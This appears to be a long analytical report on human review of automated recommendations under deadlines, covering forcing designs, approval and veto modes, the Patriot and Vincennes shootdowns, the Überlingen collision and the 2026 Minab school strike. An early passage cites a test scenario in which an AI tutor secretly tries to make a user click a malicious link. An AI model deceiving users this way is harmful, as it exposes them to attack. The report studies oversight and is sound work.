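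The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts. The model answered the parts it was sure of, people answered the rest, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy then depended less on whether the model had been right, but it did not improve overall. It changed from 43.5 to 35.8 percent where the model had been right and from 19.3 to 20.5 percent where it had been wrong, and neither change was significant. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker dependence to people answering their parts without seeing the model's answers. However, they also describe a screen that displayed the model's proposed answers to the parts, so the screen may have hidden only the model's answer to the whole question.

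Splitting helped with questions that required several separate facts, but every final answer to the questions about deception was wrong. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten tasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An officer's checklist could fail in the same way if it covered a vehicle's speed, size and position but not whether the vehicle was an ambulance.

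### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a procedure so that people have to think before they continue. It comes from medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or pause to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. To see the advice, some participants had to click, some had to answer first, and some had to wait 30 seconds.

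When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. On these items, people found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time with forcing and 8 percent without it, but people who had no AI found it 49 percent of the time, so forcing helped only partly. The three versions of forcing did about equally well, so there is little reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would take up half of a one-minute window and, at thirty recommendations an hour, 15 minutes of every hour.

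Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Similarly, users in the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better. An organisation that chose procedures by asking officers which they preferred could easily pick the wrong ones. But it can't ignore annoyance, since officers may click through a step they resent.

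Some people benefit more than others from having to answer before they see the AI's advice. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants by how often they copied the AI's poor answers. Under time pressure, the frequent copiers scored 70 percent on hard questions when they had to answer first and 55 percent when they saw the advice first. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. People's tendency to copy stayed fairly stable during a session, so training records might show which officers need to answer first.

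A reflection machine is a more elaborate form of the same idea. It questions the person about the recommendation, for example by asking a doctor which other diagnosis would fit or pointing out that the patient is unusual. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such systems to keep people using their own judgement, but accept that the systems require at least some free time and may not suit decisions made in seconds. They also acknowledge that officers could come to answer the questions as a formality. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to prevent this, but these would probably make the length of the review unpredictable too.

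Defeaters suit a short window better because they give the officer a fact instead of a question. In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up a belief. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the basis of the recommendation, such as a warning that the satellite image is nine days old. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as a civilian identification signal from the supposed warship. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters work better against automation bias because they show the person contrary evidence. They warn that too many defeaters would overload people or teach them to ignore every defeater.

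A system of defeaters also carries a risk, because an officer who is used to seeing a warning whenever something is wrong may treat a screen without warnings as proof that all is well. If the software that searches for contrary evidence uses the same faulty database as the recommendation, it will find nothing. When there is no warning, the screen should therefore show whether the system checked an independent source and found no conflict, or had no such source to check.

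### Protocols for one minute and five minutes

The two protocols below are a synthesis of this evidence, not a tested standard. Their timings are estimates, and an organisation would have to test them with its own officers. Both assume that the display can hold back the recommendation for a few seconds and that the organisation has already chosen the independent source and the rule for conflicts.

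The first uses the example of a naval officer who must decide within 60 seconds whether to attack a fast boat.

| Time | What the officer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | Looks at the sensor picture and records a first judgement | A small boat is approaching fast; she presses "cannot tell" |
| 10–20 seconds | Reveals the recommendation; reads the age and source of its inputs and whether the case is within tested conditions | The machine recommends an attack; the radar data are fresh, the image is 40 minutes old, and the boat type is on the tested list |
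| 20–45 seconds | Consults the chosen independent source and records the result | A separate receiver picks up a fishing vessel's identification signal from the boat's position |
| 45–60 seconds | Applies the rule for conflicts and answers | The rule forbids an attack while the sources conflict, so she rejects the recommendation and keeps tracking |

This version leaves out the phone call, the explanation and any open question, because each could use up the time needed to check the independent source. It still does not amount to verification, because a hostile crew can fake a civilian signal. Whoever writes the rule has to consider how often that happens and how much harm a missed attack would do.

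In five minutes, the officer can look for a weak assumption and involve a colleague, who can work at the same time. In the second example, hospital software flags a patient for a doctor to review. When the doctor opens the software, it recommends treatment for sepsis.

| Time | What the officer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:40 | Records a first judgement and the main reason for it | "Probably not sepsis; she looked comfortable an hour ago" |
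| 0:40–1:00 | Reveals the recommendation; asks a colleague to assess the case without passing it on | "Could you look at the patient in bed 6 and tell me what you think?" |
| 1:00–1:30 | Checks the age and source of the data and the tested conditions | The blood count is from yesterday; the hospital has tested the software on similar patients |
| 1:30–1:45 | Names the assumption most likely to be wrong | The software treats a high white-cell count as a sign of infection, but her steroids could also explain it |
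| 1:45–3:15 | Looks for independent evidence on that point | At the bedside, the patient is breathing fast and has become confused |
| 3:15–4:00 | Hears the colleague's view, then reveals the recommendation | The nurse thinks she is much worse than this morning |
| 4:00–5:00 | Decides, with some time in reserve | The doctor starts treatment |

Here the check found a weakness in the machine's reasoning, but the new evidence still supported its recommendation. A doctor who had stopped after spotting the steroids might have wrongly dismissed the alert.

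Neither protocol works when recommendations arrive quickly. If thirty an hour arrive at random, there is a 39 percent chance that another will appear before the officer has finished a 60-second review. An organisation that cannot slow the recommendations or add officers will have to drop steps. The independent source should be the last step it drops, because it is the most likely to add information the machine did not have.

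## Approval, veto and what happens when time runs out

Even with a good protocol, the review window will sometimes close before the officer answers. Designers have to decide beforehand what the system does then, and they usually choose between approval mode and veto mode.

### Yes, no and silence

In approval mode, the machine acts only if the officer says yes, while in veto mode it acts unless the officer says no in time. These modes are levels 5 and 6 of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Dekker and Woods reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999).

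The naval officer in the earlier example has 60 seconds to decide whether to attack the fast boat. In both approval and veto mode, the ship attacks if she says yes and holds its fire if she says no. The modes differ only if she is still consulting her second source when the minute ends. The ship then holds its fire in approval mode and attacks in veto mode.

| | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
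| Who must answer in time | An officer who agrees with the machine | An officer who disagrees with it |
| What silence means | No action | Action |
| Likely error if the officer is slow or overloaded | A real threat goes unanswered | The machine acts on a false alarm |
| Likely error if the officer trusts the machine too much | A hasty yes | No objection |
| Effect of a broken link to the officer | The machine can do nothing | The machine acts unsupervised |

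*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of each kind. When the attic of Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in April 2019, the alarm sent an employee the message "fire" without the exact location. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to decide to call. The employee, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

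In the other failure, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver could take over at any time, but had been looking down for the last six seconds. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left, but warned the driver only in the last 0.2 seconds. A veto is of little use if the warning comes too late for the person to react.

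### How little a yes or no can add

Chiodo and colleagues classify such arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can work out. They treat the system as an oracle machine, a program that sometimes pauses, sends a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The human can also stop the program, but this does not count as an output.

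In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. An example is a route planner that offers one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query and outputs the answer, as when the driver picks from a list of routes. In an involved interaction, the program can make any number of real queries. The driver might say that she wants to visit her sister, answer questions about dates and luggage, and then get advice to take the train.

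An officer who can only accept or reject "attack boat 12" is doing trivial monitoring, in both approval mode and veto mode. She may know that boat 12 is a fishing vessel and that the attacker is boat 14 behind it, but with a yes-or-no button she can reject the attack without being able to tell the machine about boat 14. With an endpoint action, she could choose between attacking, warning the boat by radio and continuing to track it. In an involved interaction, she could enter the fishing vessel's signal and have the machine reassess every boat nearby.

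Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human the most opportunity to notice and correct problems, though they accept that it makes the system less predictable and responsibility harder to assign. Their theory models the human as an oracle that answers instantly, but every exchange with a real officer uses up part of the review window. Under a deadline, a short menu of options is therefore often the better compromise. A setup in which the human can only stop the system is called "trivial" in a technical sense, but that person may still save many lives by stopping an attack.

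### Choosing the timeout default

The timeout default is what the system does if the officer has not answered when the window closes. The threshold for acting on an alarm still applies, but the relevant probability is now the share of real threats among unanswered alarms, which can differ from the share among all alarms. Suppose officers handle 200 alarms as follows.

| | Officer says yes | Officer says no | No answer in time |
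|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real threats | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 false alarms | 5 | 60 | 35 |

Half of all the alarms are real, but only 15 of the 50 unanswered ones (30 percent) are, because these officers recognise most real threats quickly and hesitate more over false alarms. If missing a threat is twice as harmful as acting on a false alarm, the system should act when the probability of a threat is above one third. A system working without an officer should therefore act on every alarm, but one with an officer should hold back when the officer doesn't answer. If acting on a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, holding back on all 50 unanswered alarms causes 30 units (15 × 2), and acting on them all causes 35.

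The answer changes if the officer is silent because a cable has failed. If such failures have nothing to do with the threat, about 25 of 50 unanswered alarms would be real. Holding back would then lead to a loss of 50, and acting to a loss of 25. So it helps if the system can distinguish an undecided officer from a broken link and has a separate default for each. An enemy can also break the link on purpose, either to disable a defence that needs approval or to make a system in veto mode fire at the wrong target.

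At Notre-Dame, the fire alarm could have allowed enough time for someone to make the six-minute climb to the attic, then called the fire brigade unless someone cancelled. Automatic action makes sense there because a needless visit from the brigade harms nobody and wastes very little compared with what an unanswered fire destroys. Wrongly firing a missile at a passenger aircraft does much greater harm, so if the officer doesn't respond in time, the system should usually not fire.

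Delay itself does harm, so the best time for the default to take effect is sometimes before the last possible moment. Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the improvement in the decision outweighs the harm from the delay.

### Holding actions and smaller permissions

The default can also be a holding action, a limited and preferably reversible step that keeps the other options open. Suppose it costs h in itself and a fraction r of the harm from a real threat remains despite it. If p is the probability of a threat and C_miss the cost of missing one, its expected cost is

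h + p × r × C_miss

For the unanswered alarms above, p = 0.3 and a miss is a loss of 2. The expected loss per alarm is 0.60 for holding back and 0.70 for acting. A holding action that itself causes a loss of 0.1 and prevents three quarters of the harm has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, much less than either.

Some precautions are reversible. A ship can turn away from a suspicious boat and warn it by radio, a doctor can take blood and watch a patient more closely, and a child-protection agency can visit a family the same night without removing the child. But a step that looks reversible to the side taking it may alarm the other. If a government puts its nuclear forces on alert because of a doubtful warning, its enemy may think it is preparing to attack.

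Commanders can also authorise a narrower automatic response in advance. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), one setting on the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system flags threatening tracks for the crew to engage by hand, while another automatically fires at threats that meet set parameters unless someone stops it. Tighter parameters limit what the automatic setting can hit by mistake, but may leave more real threats unengaged.

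Designers can sometimes extend the deadline too. An operator who can abort an interceptor in flight can keep deciding after launch, and a ship that moves away from a threat may gain minutes. But if an officer can extend the deadline without limit, repeated extensions become a decision to do nothing, so each extension needs its own deadline and default.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Patriot worked lower in the atmosphere, where the radar picture was more cluttered and mistakes were more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had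 helped to show that the mode did not suit conventional air threats, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led the Army to change its position.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

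On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the failures behind this:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fitted them.
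- The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had no codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

The crew's display showed a missile symbol coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. They fired, but the target was a Tornado aircraft, and both airmen aboard died. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

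Other accounts give different times. Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification to its destruction, but that includes the interceptor's flight. The inquiry's figure of one minute is the best evidence for how long this crew had to decide.

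It is also unclear whether this was a failure of veto mode. The inquiry states that the crew launched the missile, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents a human confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these, a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. The two reports were therefore not independent evidence of a missile.

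According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order removed the last obstacle to firing. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* suggests instead that the staff believed they had to launch quickly. If Hawley is right, the standby order failed to delay firing because the same command both prepared the launchers and let them fire.

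Between these two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed specific permission for each engagement, and getting it often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script.

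The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* doubts that this would have helped much, because even experienced operators would have had very little time and information to decide whether to overrule the computer. The two views are compatible if operators get better evidence along with more control. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, added other recommendations, including an identification check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

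### Too early or too late

The Tornado crew could have learned more by waiting, but the delay might have killed them if the missile had been real. Dekker and Woods studied a similar dilemma in air traffic control. Planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and controllers to step in only when something went wrong. The researchers gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display of this future system and gave them problems to solve. In one, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after starting to climb, near a stream of rush-hour traffic.

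The controllers could not agree on what to do. If they intervened early, they would have to take control of many aircraft at once, with little justification and too much work, because they did not yet know which were in danger. If they waited until they knew, they would have very little time to give a few aircraft detailed instructions. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything at all. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training cannot remove it.

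The study was small and exploratory, and the participants had no hard time limit, so it does not show how often controllers would fail in practice. It does explain why an alarm that calls the human in at a fixed threshold may not help. A low threshold interrupts people before they can judge the problem, while a high one alerts them only after it is out of control. Experience may not teach them when to intervene either, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine report continuously how much difficulty it is having, so that the human can start investigating before having to decide.

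For an officer in veto mode, the bind is weaker when a veto has minor consequences and is easy to reverse, because the officer can stop the machine on a mild suspicion and let it continue once the doubt has gone. The bind is strongest in missile defence, where a pause of a few seconds may be impossible to undo.

People may also fail to intervene after strong evidence arrives. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook returning American jets for cruise missiles and shot one down. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but nobody in the strike group gave an order in the minutes that followed.

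### Correct data aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake from the Patriot crews. While fighting Iranian gunboats, they concluded that an approaching aircraft was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar.

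The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had supplied accurate data. The aircraft was climbing inside a civilian air corridor at an airliner's speed, but the crew reported that it was fast and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita are among those who later claimed that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official findings reported at the time concern only its altitude, speed and course. The crew still had to decide what kind of aircraft it was, and they misread correct measurements rather than overruling a correct identification.

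The display made this easier because it did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator during development.

Another possible cause is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen the altitude of a descending aircraft. Others think the crew mistook falling range figures for altitude. The official explanation was that people under stress made the evidence fit the attack they expected. These explanations could all be partly true, and a clear "climbing" label beside the aircraft on the display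 would have helped prevent most of these errors.

### When pilots must obey the machine

Airline pilots must normally follow a machine's instructions in one emergency, an impending mid-air collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend if they come too close. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructions came for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

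The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people aboard. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do in such a conflict. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

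Requiring pilots to obey TCAS is defensible because its task is very narrow. It only has to determine how to keep aircraft apart vertically for the next half minute, not who is an enemy or what a pilot intends. Engineers had tested it on large numbers of simulated encounters, and airlines had used it for years. A needless climb also does little harm, while a missed warning can kill everyone on two aircraft.

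The strongest reason is that the two TCAS units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so each pilot's safety depends on the other pilot following the advice. A pilot who departs from it, even for a sensible reason, may fly into the path of one who follows it. The controller could not give a reliable second opinion, because his radar picture updated only every few seconds and did not show the TCAS instructions.

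The Patriot batteries met none of these conditions. Their computers had to tell enemies from friends among many kinds of aircraft and missile. According to *Machine Failing*, tests had already shown that the computers could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault. The Tornado could not coordinate with the battery because its transponder was not responding, and the crew could not undo a hit. A rule of obedience would have required the crew to act as they did.

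Missile warning does not meet the condition of long testing, because no country has experienced a real nuclear missile attack. The task of sepsis software is not narrow enough, since patients differ in many ways and the doctor can see things at the bedside that are missing from the software's data. A system that destroys incoming rockets a few metres from a vehicle is closer to TCAS. Its task is narrow and engineers can test it thousands of times, but the rocket is not designed to work with the system, and fragments may hit people standing nearby.

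## What the organisation must do before the alert

An officer with sixty seconds cannot check whether the map behind a recommendation is ten years old or whether engineers ever tested the software in fog, but somebody else could have checked weeks earlier. When the organisation settles such questions in advance, the officer has more time for what nobody can know until the alert, such as where the boat is now or how the patient looks. The officer has no way to catch some errors, as in the American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

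### The strike on 28 February 2026

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school while it was in session on the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Counts of the dead differ. The research group Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). O'Connor (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

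O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes an American official saying that the failures went back years and needed further study. The account below therefore relies on satellite images and anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in where the blame falls.

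The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show a wall separating the school from the base since 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The American target list did not reflect these changes. One person told the newspaper that the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, so it is unclear how the list labelled the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database behind the list, and each site has an agency responsible for updating its entry. According to the New York Times, as summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Central Command officers drew up the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

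In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, yet reviewers kept revalidating the school as a military target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes at the site but its findings never reached the database. The software for preparing targets also displayed alerts asking users to recheck old intelligence. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

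One more check should have come just before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers usually look over targets 24 to 48 hours beforehand and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has confirmed publicly that the school went through this check. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have had an updated review, given the speed and scale of the campaign.

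### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon had dismissed most of the staff whose work was to prevent such strikes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica reports that Central Command refilled "a handful" of its posts for the Iran campaign. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have started months ahead, mapping where civilians lived and worked and updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other forbidden targets.

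That work might well have saved the school. But the entry had been wrong since about 2016, and it went uncorrected from 2023 to early 2025, when the centre existed and was growing. The cuts removed a chance to catch the error but did not create the error. A defence official also told The Intercept that the leadership would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

The centre has developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise, making the task over thirty times as fast. A gain that size across all the centre's work would more than make up for the lost staff, since nine people need to be only about four and a half times as fast to do the work of forty. But the figure covers one task and does not measure the accuracy of the assessments. An assessment that drew on the old entry would still have described a military site,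 however quickly it was produced.

### What the last person could have seen

Suppose an officer had five minutes to confirm this target. The database listed a military site, and its coordinates matched a building beside a real naval base. Rereading the entry would have confirmed the target, as a circular check did before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

Looking at the satellite image might not have helped the officer. Albergotti's sources describe the changes as subtle, but Marta Bo, a legal researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says that recent images clearly showed a school, with painted walls and sports fields. Both descriptions could be right, because someone who already suspects a school can easily recognise a playground. An officer who saw only a current picture and a label reading "military" had little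 reason to suspect a school.

An internet search would have found the school. If a search and a comparison of images took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. No officer could fit that into the first day of a war, but twenty analysts could have finished in a little over one working day each. The Israeli army has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing their target lists, so there was time for these checks.

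The senior commanders only had to refuse to use entries that the software had marked as out of date. Unlike an officer at the end of the chain, they could do this without discovering that the building was a school. According to Cohen's sources, they chose to use the entries. It remains unclear who finally approved the school as a target.

### How much was AI to blame?

Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were at fault because analysts had missed changes in the images and publicly available information. They said AI would be less likely to make these mistakes, and that the military used it mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had probably been on a list for years. Bo, relying on early press reports, also thought AI was unlikely to be the main cause. Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment to the Washington Post.

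Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "a human made that final call, not Claude", but also admitted that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran.

Critics blame the speed of the campaign and the military's reliance on AI. O'Connor cites press reports in which American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that operators have very little time to review targets, and that a design flaw can do disproportionate damage when software combines so much of the intelligence. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm,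 said that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or classified it as military, and the faulty entry was older than the AI tools. That supports Albergotti's sources on that narrow point. AI may still have contributed by making it possible to strike so many targets on the first day, which left less time to check each one. The reported rush fits this explanation but does not prove it, because commanders in a hurry can also misuse a paper list. The ignored alerts complicate the charge of over-reliance, since the software was right there and people overruled it.

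### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the oversight of an AI system into at least three layers, which can be used to sort these failures. In real-time oversight, someone watches individual outputs and can stop, change or override one before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on a patient. In systemic oversight, someone looks across many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm, as when a developer notices that the software's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining on the basis of patients' reports.

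Gaube and colleagues do not discuss Minab, so the table is an interpretation of the press reports.

| Layer | What went wrong, as reported |
|---|---|
| Real-time | Commanders approved targets despite the age alerts; the check 24 to 48 hours before, if it took place, did not remove the school |
| Systemic | The analyst's concern and the surveillance tool's findings did not correct the database; the Pentagon cut the staff who would have updated the no-strike list |
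| Compliance | Commanders were able to bypass the alerts; nobody with the power to enforce the civilian-protection plan stopped its dismantling |

Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general examined that plan and found that officials were effectively shutting down parts of it. The inspector general's report is dated 13 May, ten weeks after the strike. An audit completed after a strike can still prevent the next mistake, but only if someone is required to act on it.

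The systemic layer also includes learning from the strike. The military normally has intelligence analysts fully review a notable strike. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered such a review for Minab by early July, and Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the review. Either way, commanders kept choosing targets for months without an account of what had gone wrong at Minab.

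### Work that can come earlier

The organisation must first keep its data current. Suppose that 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After ten years, the share still in their original use is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, so about 180 of 1,000 ten-year-old entries would no longer match the building. Alerts next to each entry are a weak defence if a busy commander can dismiss them all. A timeout default is stronger, with each entry expiring on a set date and staying off the list until an analyst has checked it again. Such a rule would have removed the Minab target, which stayed on the list because nobody intervened.

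Software could do part of the checking. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a proposal from targeting experts to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. An enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a review rather than rule out the target by itself. The comparison would at least have given someone a reason to look at the building in Minab.

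Leaders can also decide beforehand how certain the officer must be before acting, and how that differs between a warning shot and a missile. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should agree which judgements stay human before they fully adopt AI systems. He describes British practice, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, given its effects on allies, local support and the eventual peace. No officer should have to work out the policy question from scratch in a minute, although some of the answer will depend on events that day.

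To define the system's tested range, the organisation should count its tests separately for each important condition, because the overall error rate may not hold in all of them. If the system makes no errors in 300 tests, its true error rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms. But if only ten of those tests took place in snow, the error rate in snow could be as high as 26 percent at the same confidence level. The organisation should either block recommendations outside the tested range or label them clearly.

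It also needs a rule for switching the system off. Suppose a hospital's software normally makes a serious error in 2 percent of its recommendations, and a team audits 100 of them every week. A rule to suspend the software after seven or more errors in a week would, by chance, suspend it about once in five years even if the error rate stayed at 2 percent. If the rate rose to 10 percent, the rule would have an 88 percent chance of suspending the software in the first week. The officer on duty needs only a notice that the software is off and a procedure for working without it. The rule depends on learning which recommendations were wrong, which a hospital can often do but a missile-warning centre rarely can, except for false alarms.

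Rehearsal can let officers experience rare failures before a real one occurs. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small and used a simulation, but it supports having trainees practise with an aid that sometimes fails rather than only telling them that it can.

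### Does a second person help?

Organisations often respond to a serious error by requiring a second signature. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires one for remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though these systems are especially likely to be used in those fields.

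The word "separately" matters a great deal. If one reviewer misses 30 percent of the machine's wrong recommendations, the benefit of adding a second depends on why reviewers miss them.

| Situation | One reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 30% | 9% |
| In 20% of cases the fault is in data both rely on | 30% | 21% |
| Each checks less because the other is there | 55% | 30% |

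In the second row, neither reviewer can catch the shared fault, and each independently misses an eighth of the other errors. In the third, two distracted reviewers do no better than one careful reviewer. Two officers reading the Minab entry would have fit the second row, and perhaps the third as well.

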